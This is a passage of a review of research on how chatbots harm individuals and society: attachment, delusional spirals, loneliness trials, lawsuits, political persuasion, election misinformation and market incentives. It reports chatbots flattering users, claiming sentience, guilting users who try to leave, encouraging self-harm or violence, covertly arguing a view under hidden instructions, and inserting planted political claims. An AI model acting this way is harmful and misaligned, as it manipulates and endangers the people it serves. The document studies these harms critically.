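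Kirk and colleagues found the pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that one extra person would develop it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. The pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, and does not measure whether someone has lost sleep or friends. The moderately warm versions had the largest effects on attachment, and the most effusive one put people off. The researchers also think that developers overestimate how much people want warmth, because the ratings used in training usually follow short conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

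Some chatbot products make it harder for users to end a conversation. *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, an audit of six companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, found that five used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), these tactics included appeals to guilt and metaphorical physical restraint, and they increased engagement. However, the same summary describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

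### When conversations turn delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of long harmful conversations. It covers the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Many of these people came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats involved GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. In a check on 560 messages, the Gemini model's coding matched that of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

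Typically, a user suggested an idea, and the chatbot restated it approvingly and added that it was unique or had enormous implications. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. Around half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character from the story.

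After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romantic talk may have prolonged these conversations, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

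Another 82 messages contained violent thoughts about other people. Moore and colleagues say in most of the paper that the chatbot then encouraged violence in a third of cases, but one passage says 17%. They also report that the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so the passage may have confused the two results.

The logs record what these conversations were like but don't establish that flattery caused the delusions. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no medical diagnoses or comparison group of people who used chatbots without trouble. Chatbots may flatter those people just as often.

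Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *From Reliance to Overreliance* by studying logs from a broader group. They analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that consisted only of fictional role-play. They found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important decisions, in 63.2% of the conversations. These behaviours appeared in only 9.8% of the users' turns, and the researchers saw evidence of harm in 10.5% of the conversations. Many people evidently rely on a companion chatbot without visible harm in the transcript, although harms such as a neglected friendship or a failed exam would not appear there.

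Newer models have not eliminated the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) reconstructed conversations from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals and tested how current chatbots would continue them. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. No new users took part, so this is evidence of a continuing risk but not of further harm.

### Private information

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, far above their ratings for other signs of attachment. Warmer versions of the chatbot raised this comfort slightly. Discussing emotional topics rather than politics raised it more, by 4 points in the first week and 9 in the fourth.

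A disclosure harms the user when someone uses the information against them, or when fear of this makes them miserable. Moore and colleagues studied chat logs that included sexual role-play and talk of suicide, and are withholding the full logs to protect the people who wrote them. A partner, employer or thief with access to a user's account would have no such obligation to keep the logs private.

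There is much less evidence about how often such leaks harm anyone. The privacy violations in the Replika study are mostly things the chatbot said, such as hints that it knew what a user was wearing. The chatbot may have invented some of these statements, and the screenshots cannot show what data the company held. Users' impressions are not a reliable guide to this either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even participants whose chatbot had no access to their earlier conversations rated the warm versions as 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Users can still be afraid, and one of Chandra and colleagues' respondents described a constant sense of being watched on the phone.

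### Harm to other people

Agreeable chatbots can make users less likely to apologise to people they have quarrelled with. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 75% of participants with a critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those with an agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot's replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A chatbot is given only the user's side of a quarrel, so it has little to compare that account with unless it asks.

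Chatbots can also give more drastic advice. A chatbot told one person in Chandra and colleagues' survey to call the police on their mother after an argument. Replika approved when a user asked about hitting a brother with a belt. In one of Moore and colleagues' logs, a man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge.

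Such a reply injures a third party only if the user acts on it. The user is then responsible too, but the reply still matters, as a friend's encouragement of a violent man would. The studies recorded replies, intentions and users' own accounts, but none tracked what happened to the brother or the mother. Their evidence is therefore better at showing how a chatbot could contribute to an assault or a family rift than how often it does.

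In their Replika study, Zhang and colleagues also describe a less obvious kind of harm, which they call relational. Some users kept a romantic relationship with Replika secret from a human partner. A partner who finds out may feel betrayed, even if the chatbot wrote nothing unkind.

### Loneliness, dependence and wellbeing

Trials are the best available evidence on whether chatbots make people lonelier, and so far they have found small average effects. The clearest result comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software to block more than 30 assistants.

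The people who went without for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 of a standard deviation, although only 442 people answered that survey. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

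Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so romances with chatbots cannot explain the result. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to an AI. Even practical questions, such as those about a recipe or a spreadsheet, give people a reason to talk to each other. But participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give something up may expect to feel better. Among those who described how their social lives had changed, about as many reported little or no change as an improvement.

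Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned open-ended ones. Participants using voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though this advantage shrank with heavy use.

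The most widely quoted finding from the trial is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is a correlation, and loneliness could have led people to talk for longer. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

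Companion chatbots might be expected to have larger effects, but the longest study of them is a survey rather than a trial. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers accounted for how people had felt at the start, so the study is more informative than a single survey. But they measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same follow-up, so they could not establish which changed first. Almost two-thirds of the original group were missing from the follow-up, and those people may have fared differently.

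In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A comparison with 1,506 people in a separate study, who talked to the chatbot only once, suggests that the political conversations slightly improved emotional health and the emotional ones had no effect. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this explanation is tentative.

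Chatbots can also help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly after using a chatbot built for therapy. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that the chatbot was better than waiting but not that it was as good as a therapist. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, although this benefit faded over the month. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit companion chatbots with easing their loneliness and even their suicidal thoughts. Some people may also have nobody else to talk to, especially in the middle of the night.

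### Crisis estimates, clinical records and lawsuits

Companies have by far the most data on users in crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same rates held for the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI counted in December 2026, the first group would include about 1.8 million people a week and the second about 840,000.

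These figures measure how many people show signs of crisis while using ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many would be in crisis anyway, and some may get useful help. The estimates also depend on automated detection. Moore and colleagues are cautious about such detection because people use euphemisms for suicide and software can misclassify role-play as real intent. In their own study, they confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that the Gemini model had flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

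Clinical records come closer than chat logs to identifying harm, because a clinician has met the patients. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large set of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Such notes will miss some cases, because they include only what patients mention and clinicians think worth writing down. A patient's worsening illness may also have led to the chatbot use rather than resulted from it.

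The best-known lawsuits concern the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after forming an attachment to a persona on Character.AI. His mother sued the company in Florida in October 2024. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, she alleges that he withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

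The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. That November, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. The complaints give only the plaintiffs' account, which would remain untested in court if the cases settled.

Chatbot companies have changed their products amid legal and public pressure. In August 2025, OpenAI said it planned to direct more users to crisis services and to send some conversations about physical danger to human reviewers. Character.AI later announced it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

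### Do chatbots cause harm or attract people in distress?

People may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress, which makes it hard to tell whether chatbots caused that distress. This problem affects the press tally of crises that JCOTS cites, and especially correlations between heavy use and loneliness and counts of users in crisis.

Randomised trials largely avoid it, because they assign chatbots at random. They provide good evidence that sycophantic replies have a short-term effect on how people judge their own conflicts, and that a warmer chatbot increases attachment. The evidence that everyday use slightly increases loneliness is weaker, since it rests mainly on one trial with a small effect.

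But trials of this size reveal very little about rare, severe harms. If a chatbot caused one psychotic episode among every 10,000 users in a month, a one-month trial with 2,000 people would most likely have no cases. Researchers also monitor participants and step in when somebody is in danger, which makes the worst outcomes even less likely during a trial. So a chatbot could severely harm a few people even if a trial finds no average effect on wellbeing.

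Chat logs, clinical notes and court documents make it likely that chatbots have worsened some crises involving delusions or suicide. In the logs, chatbots affirmed delusions and occasionally encouraged self-harm. Nobody can yet estimate how many of these crises would have ended differently without the chatbot, or how many others a chatbot helped to prevent.

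## Harm to society from many conversations at once

Trials too small to detect rare, severe harms can still detect an effect too slight for any participant to notice. Such an effect may matter if it pushes tens of millions of people in the same direction. Most claims that chatbots harm society depend on effects of this kind.

### How a small effect adds up

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, and 30% of them have talked to a chatbot that favours one candidate. If the chatbot raises support for that candidate by 2 percentage points among those 3 million people, support among all voters rises by 0.6 points, which is the share of voters exposed multiplied by the average effect on them (0.30 × 2).

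That comes to 60,000 votes. Of every 50 people who talked to the chatbot, 49 vote as they would have anyway. But if all 60,000 votes come from a rival who would otherwise have won by 50.5% to 49.5%, the rival loses by 49.9% to 50.1%. The same votes would not change the winner of a contest that stood at 55% to 45%.

The calculation assumes that all the votes change in the same direction. If half of the exposed voters had used a chatbot that favoured the rival just as strongly, 60,000 people would still have changed their votes, but the result would not have changed.

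A changed election result harms the public if the chatbot misled the voters who switched, or if somebody used it to steer the election without their knowledge. Voters who switch because they learned something true about a candidate are not harmed.

### Why one shared model differs from many advisers

When millions of people consult the same model, they may all get the same mistaken advice. Friends, colleagues and local experts have always given bad advice too, but they tend to make different mistakes, many of which cancel out across a population.

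A standard formula gives the size of the difference. Suppose many people each ask an adviser what share of public spending goes on foreign aid, and someone averages the answers:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of answers, σ² is the variance of a single answer, and σ is roughly the size of a typical error. The correlation r between any two errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The formula assumes that every answer has the same variance and every pair the same correlation. The variance of the sum of the answers is nσ² from the individual answers plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average.

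If a typical answer is wrong by 10 percentage points, the typical error of the average is as follows.

| Answers averaged (n) | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 10 |

Averaging the judgments of more advisers almost eliminates their independent errors, but not the errors they share. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, a hundred advisers are about as accurate as five independent ones, and adding thousands more barely helps.

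When many people rely on the same source, they can all be wrong at once, even though the average person is no more likely to be wrong. Suppose a million voters each ask a chatbot when registration closes, and every answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 50,000 people get a wrong date. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all million get a wrong date and a 95% chance that nobody does. The expected number is 50,000 in both cases, but a shared error could keep far more people from voting.

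Real advisers fall between these extremes. Friends read the same newspapers, so their errors are correlated too, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. Broadcasters and search engines were also shared sources for millions of people long before chatbots. But rivals can read a newspaper's mistake and correct it in public, while few outsiders see the mistakes a chatbot makes in private conversations.

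### Political persuasion

In experiments, chatbots change political opinions more than most campaign material does. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, they had Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Political advertising probably moves vote choices by less than one percentage point. David Rand, one of the researchers, still called the result "not a huge effect" in Scientific American.

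Moving someone along such a scale doesn't necessarily change their vote, since a person who moves from 70 to 72 was going to vote for that candidate anyway. About a third of the effect remained a month later, so the 0.6 points in the earlier example would shrink to 0.2. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which real voters might not know.

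The effects are larger for policies, on which people often have weaker views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a campaign that only told a chatbot to persuade people could, in principle, spread false claims unintentionally.

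Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a chatbot. In the treatment group, the chatbot tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so opinion polls could miss this influence.

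All of these researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the topic. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states and let them use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

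The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert version shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw it. As in the election example, the overall effect of roughly 0.034 standard deviations comes from multiplying two numbers. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing the argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on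 those who saw it was 0.068 standard deviations.

But low exposure explains only part of the gap, because 0.068 is still far below 0.36. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open condition. Participants also became suspicious. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

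A company determined to shift opinion might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues found. They changed only the assistant's instructions, told it to be restrained and studied one issue for eight weeks. They did not retrain the model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. On the other hand, they picked an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The study is the best evidence so far that laboratory results overstate how much a chatbot can change public opinion in ordinary use.

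Data on what people ask support the same conclusion. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed figures for April and May 2026 released by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. But these are percentages of conversations, not people. At half a percent, someone who has 200 conversations a year would have one about politics, so a small share of conversations could still involve a large share of voters.

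Persuasion can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. The distrust that protects people from manipulation therefore also makes their mistakes harder to correct.

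The experiments measured opinions and signatures. For these effects to damage an election, somebody would have to steer many users in one direction, the users would have to keep talking to the chatbot, and the opposing campaign would have to fail to win them back. Attempts at steering have already happened. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, so clumsily that users noticed at once.

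### Wrong answers about news and elections

A chatbot can also mislead the public when nobody intends it to. One of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages and assessed the replies.

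In the EBU-BBC study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue of any kind. Serious problems with sources affected 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The 45% figure is often quoted as an error rate, as in the headline of *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, but an answer with a missing or wrong source may still be true, even if it is harder to check.

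An earlier BBC study, in February 2025, found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked, according to DW. In the EBU's press release (2025), the BBC's Peter Archer acknowledged some improvement. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots get the news wrong.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The audit covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Accuracy differed substantially between products and between questions in English and Spanish.

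McQue (2026) reported on the audit for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the main figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or out of date, compared with about one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

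Other tests before the same election produced very different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides with basic errors at rates as high as 48%. It takes much less for an answer to be incomplete than misleading, and 48% is the highest error rate rather than the typical one, so 5.9% is the most relevant of these figures for harm to voters.

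That figure describes test answers, and voters do not use the seven products equally. ChatGPT has far more American users than Claude, so most voters' experience is probably closer to ChatGPT's record. The products also do not always make the same mistakes, so somebody who checks one chatbot against another has a fair chance of catching an error. People in the same district who rely on the same product do not get this protection by comparing answers with each other.

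Suppose a million voters each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of them, or 59,000 people, got a misleading answer. If one in 20 of those people acted on it, about 3,000 would lose their vote. The one in 20 is invented, because the audits did not follow any voters. They also did not test what the same people would have learned from a search engine or a neighbour, which might have been worse. Some uses of language models improve the information people find. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"*, cite figures from the search engine Bing, where models working in the background cut clickbait sources by 31% and increased authoritative content by 18%.

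The EBU also warns that people who no longer know what to trust will trust nothing and withdraw from democratic life. Its journalists measured the quality of chatbots' answers but did not measure users' trust. Bad answers could have that effect if users noticed the errors and blamed the news organisations. But users who noticed might sensibly stop asking chatbots about the news, and those who did not would be misinformed and keep trusting the chatbots. In 2025 only 7% of people who read news online got any of it from chatbots, although 15% of those under 25 did.

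### Narrower ideas and viewpoints

Suppose 500 students each write an essay on how to reduce traffic in their town. Without a chatbot, they come up with 60 different proposals between them. With one, every essay is better written, but they come up with only 15. The town has fewer ideas to choose from, even though no student has lost anything and a teacher marking the essays one by one would record an improvement.

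Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that chatbots are having this kind of effect on culture, morals and creative work. They blame the interface, which presents a finished answer in a single confident voice, and argue that this discourages people from comparing perspectives. They also argue that because chatbots' answers tend towards the average, people who rely on them start to write and think alike.

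Their paper is a narrative review, which brings together existing studies without new data or a combined estimate of the effect. They describe the studies they chose as illustrative. Some of the evidence is about the models rather than their users, such as research that found a slight left-leaning bias in most larger models. A bias shared by several companies' models is a correlated error in the sense of the formula, and users could not avoid it by switching chatbots. But the same research found that models differ, and that a single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

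Ghosh and colleagues suggest that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, can add up to considerable influence. Velez and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, at least for one issue over eight weeks. The effect showed no clear growth in their weekly surveys, and participants whose habits gave the assistant more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as other participants but were no more persuaded. Years of slanted answers on many subjects might have a different effect.

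Ghosh and colleagues blame chatbots both for making people's views more alike and for confirming, through sycophancy, whatever each person already believes. These claims are in tension, because a chatbot that agreed with everyone would preserve or deepen people's disagreements. Both effects could occur together if people came to use the same phrases and examples while growing surer of opposite conclusions. Researchers would therefore have to measure wording, ideas and opinions separately, and compare whole groups of people rather than one user's work before and after.

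As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues propose showing users several personas at once, each with a different perspective. This may well encourage people to think through a question. It would do less to reduce factual errors, because the same model usually produces all the personas, and they could all repeat the same mistake.

### Making abuse or prejudice seem normal

McGlynn and colleagues argue that chatbots help create a culture in which violence against women is more likely, for instance by affirming myths about rape or letting abusive language go unchallenged. One such reply might not change a user's views, but millions of them could make such attitudes seem normal, including to people who already partly share them.

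Companies may train their models on users' chats. If those chats include misogynistic or sexually violent material, the model may learn to produce more of it for other people. McGlynn and colleagues consider this likely, but they infer it from how companies train chatbots. Filtering the chats before training would weaken the effect, but outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly a company does that.

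There is very little direct evidence. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and any form of violence against women and girls. Six looked only at Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and five were peer-reviewed. These studies help to show what chatbots have said, but they can't show that users became more tolerant of abuse or committed more of it.

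The experiments on persuasion and sycophancy make the first step plausible, since they found that conversations with chatbots can change opinions and that agreeable replies make people surer they were right in a quarrel. But hearing a chatbot agree in a single dispute is different from forming attitudes to women over decades, among family, friends and colleagues. Chatbots could also reduce prejudice. Velez and colleagues note that persuasive chatbots have shifted even deeply ingrained prejudices. A chatbot that calmly challenged a myth about rape might do more good than one that refused to discuss it.

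Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that agrees with a hostile statement, ignores it or disputes it, and measuring their attitudes some weeks later. They would need to avoid making participants more hostile, which may limit what the experiment could test.

### Why societal harm is hard to measure

A randomised trial needs a comparison group that chatbots have not affected, and a whole society has no such group. About half of American adults use chatbots, and the rest read what those users write, argue with them and live under the governments they help elect. If chatbot users pass on a false belief to friends in the control group, the trial will underestimate the chatbots' effect.

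Small effects also require very large studies. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people at the end of their experiment, and their estimate of 0.034 was only just distinguishable from zero. An effect half as large could still matter in a close election, but measuring it with the same relative precision would take about four times as many people, or more than 10,000, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants.

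Many of the feared changes would also take years. Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, discuss the worry that companion chatbots could relieve loneliness so well that people withdraw from their communities. A choir might lose one singer a year this way and close after ten years, but the town's bus service, rents and age structure would also have changed by then, so nobody could confidently say which change caused the closure.

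Comparing places with heavy and light use of companion chatbots would not settle whether the chatbots make people lonelier, because the places with heavy use may have been lonelier to begin with. Campos-Castillo and colleagues suggest that people turn to chatbots partly because they lack other resources. They cite a survey of young people from sexual and gender minorities, in which transgender and non-binary respondents were more likely than the others to have talked to a chatbot as a friend for several days or longer.

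Researchers lack good figures on exposure. Çetin and colleagues point out that there is no equivalent of Google Trends for chatbots, and that public data are too sparse to establish whether chatbots have replaced ordinary search. The detailed figures on political conversations come from one company and describe one chatbot, whose users may differ from those of other chatbots.

Differences in timing can help researchers look for such effects. Eight American states with enough data held primary elections in May 2026, and the analysis of Claude conversations compared them with 22 states that voted later. Political conversations rose by about 20% in the May states relative to the others, while conversations about related subjects such as personal finance did not rise similarly. The comparison measured how much people used a chatbot, not how it affected them. If a company introduced a feature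 in some regions months before others, researchers could use the same method to look for changes in turnout or trust. The company would have to publish the dates and choose the regions for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied.

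## Harm through markets, institutions and rules

Structural harms begin when a company or government makes a business or policy choice that alters something lasting, such as a source of income, a contract or a staffing level. The change affects who is exposed to harm, who profits and who can object. For example, outside researchers can measure a chatbot's effect on turnout or trust only if the company releases the figures they need. This arrangement does very little harm to any one user, but it determines who can discover a fault.

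Each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. It is usually easy to show that a company made the choice, and much harder to show that people were worse off because of it.

### Revenue from engagement and advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI decided to introduce advertising on ChatGPT. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that advertising gives chatbot companies the incentives that degraded social media. Dependent users are less likely to switch to a rival, agreeable replies keep people talking, and intimate details make advertising more valuable. A company can also sell its chatbot's ability to change people's minds.

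In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) wants the law to ban undisclosed promotion in companion chats, where a sales pitch can pass for a friend's suggestion. One unwanted purchase is a trivial loss, but he expects the effects across millions of conversations to be transformative.

The incentive to keep people talking is less simple than it looks, because computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) pointed out. A rough formula shows when longer use pays:

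monthly profit from one user = s + (a − c) × h

Here s is the subscription fee, a is advertising income per hour, c is computing cost per hour and h is the number of hours. Suppose an hour of chat costs the company 2 cents. A subscriber who pays $10 and chats for 60 hours costs $1.20 to serve, and every extra hour lowers the profit. If advertising brings in 3 cents an hour, every extra hour raises the profit. A company that relies on subscriptions still wants people attached enough to renew, but it gains nothing from longer use beyond that.

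The evidence of harm to users is indirect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more eager to return, and in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, manipulative goodbye messages increased engagement. The Iowa Attorney General published a letter that calls manipulating users to increase retention a "dark pattern", a design that undermines free choice. None of this shows that advertising made a chatbot worse. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by sending the same prompts from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the replies.

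Users and regulators may also find it hard to object. Goutbeek thinks European law already contains many of the right principles but will be hard to enforce, because much of the harm happens in private conversations. He also says that studying companion chatbots in a clinical setting would legally make them medical devices, which blocks the research that regulators need. He proposes independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars.

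### User chats as training data

When a company trains its next model on users' conversations and ratings, one person's habits can affect the replies other people receive. If users reward flattery, the next model may flatter more, giving users more flattery to reward. This feedback loop can also improve a chatbot, such as when the company uses conversations that went badly to teach the model better replies.

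*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Character.AI acknowledges training its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The company's acknowledgement confirms that it trains on users' interactions, but not how much this training affects the model's behaviour.

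Deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it, and outsiders can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. Regulators can take the drastic step of ordering a company to destroy a model. Jones cites a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made WW International and its Kurbo programme destroy any models they had built on personal information from children under 13.

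The loop may also protect large companies from competition, since a newcomer has no archive of conversations to learn from. The size of this advantage depends on how useful chats are compared with other training data, which outsiders can rarely judge.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies often build their chatbots on another company's model. Figueroa gives the example of Snapchat, which put a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT into its users' contact lists. Such a firm can write instructions and add filters but cannot alter a closed-weight model. A fault in one supplier's model can therefore reach the users of many products with different names, and the firms they would complain to may be unable to fix it.

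Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that control of the main inputs to AI is becoming concentrated. They list computing power, specialised chips, energy contracts, cloud distribution and high-quality data, all of which raise the cost of entry for new companies.

Switching suppliers may also change less than a customer hopes. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from several families, including GPT, Llama and Qwen, all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. This is weak evidence about safety, since models that give similar metaphors could still differ in how they respond to a suicidal user.

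Open-weight models offer some escape, but a firm still needs computing power to run one. Ghosh and colleagues warn that alternatives built on the same concentrated resources would cause the same harms.

### When a chatbot replaces a person

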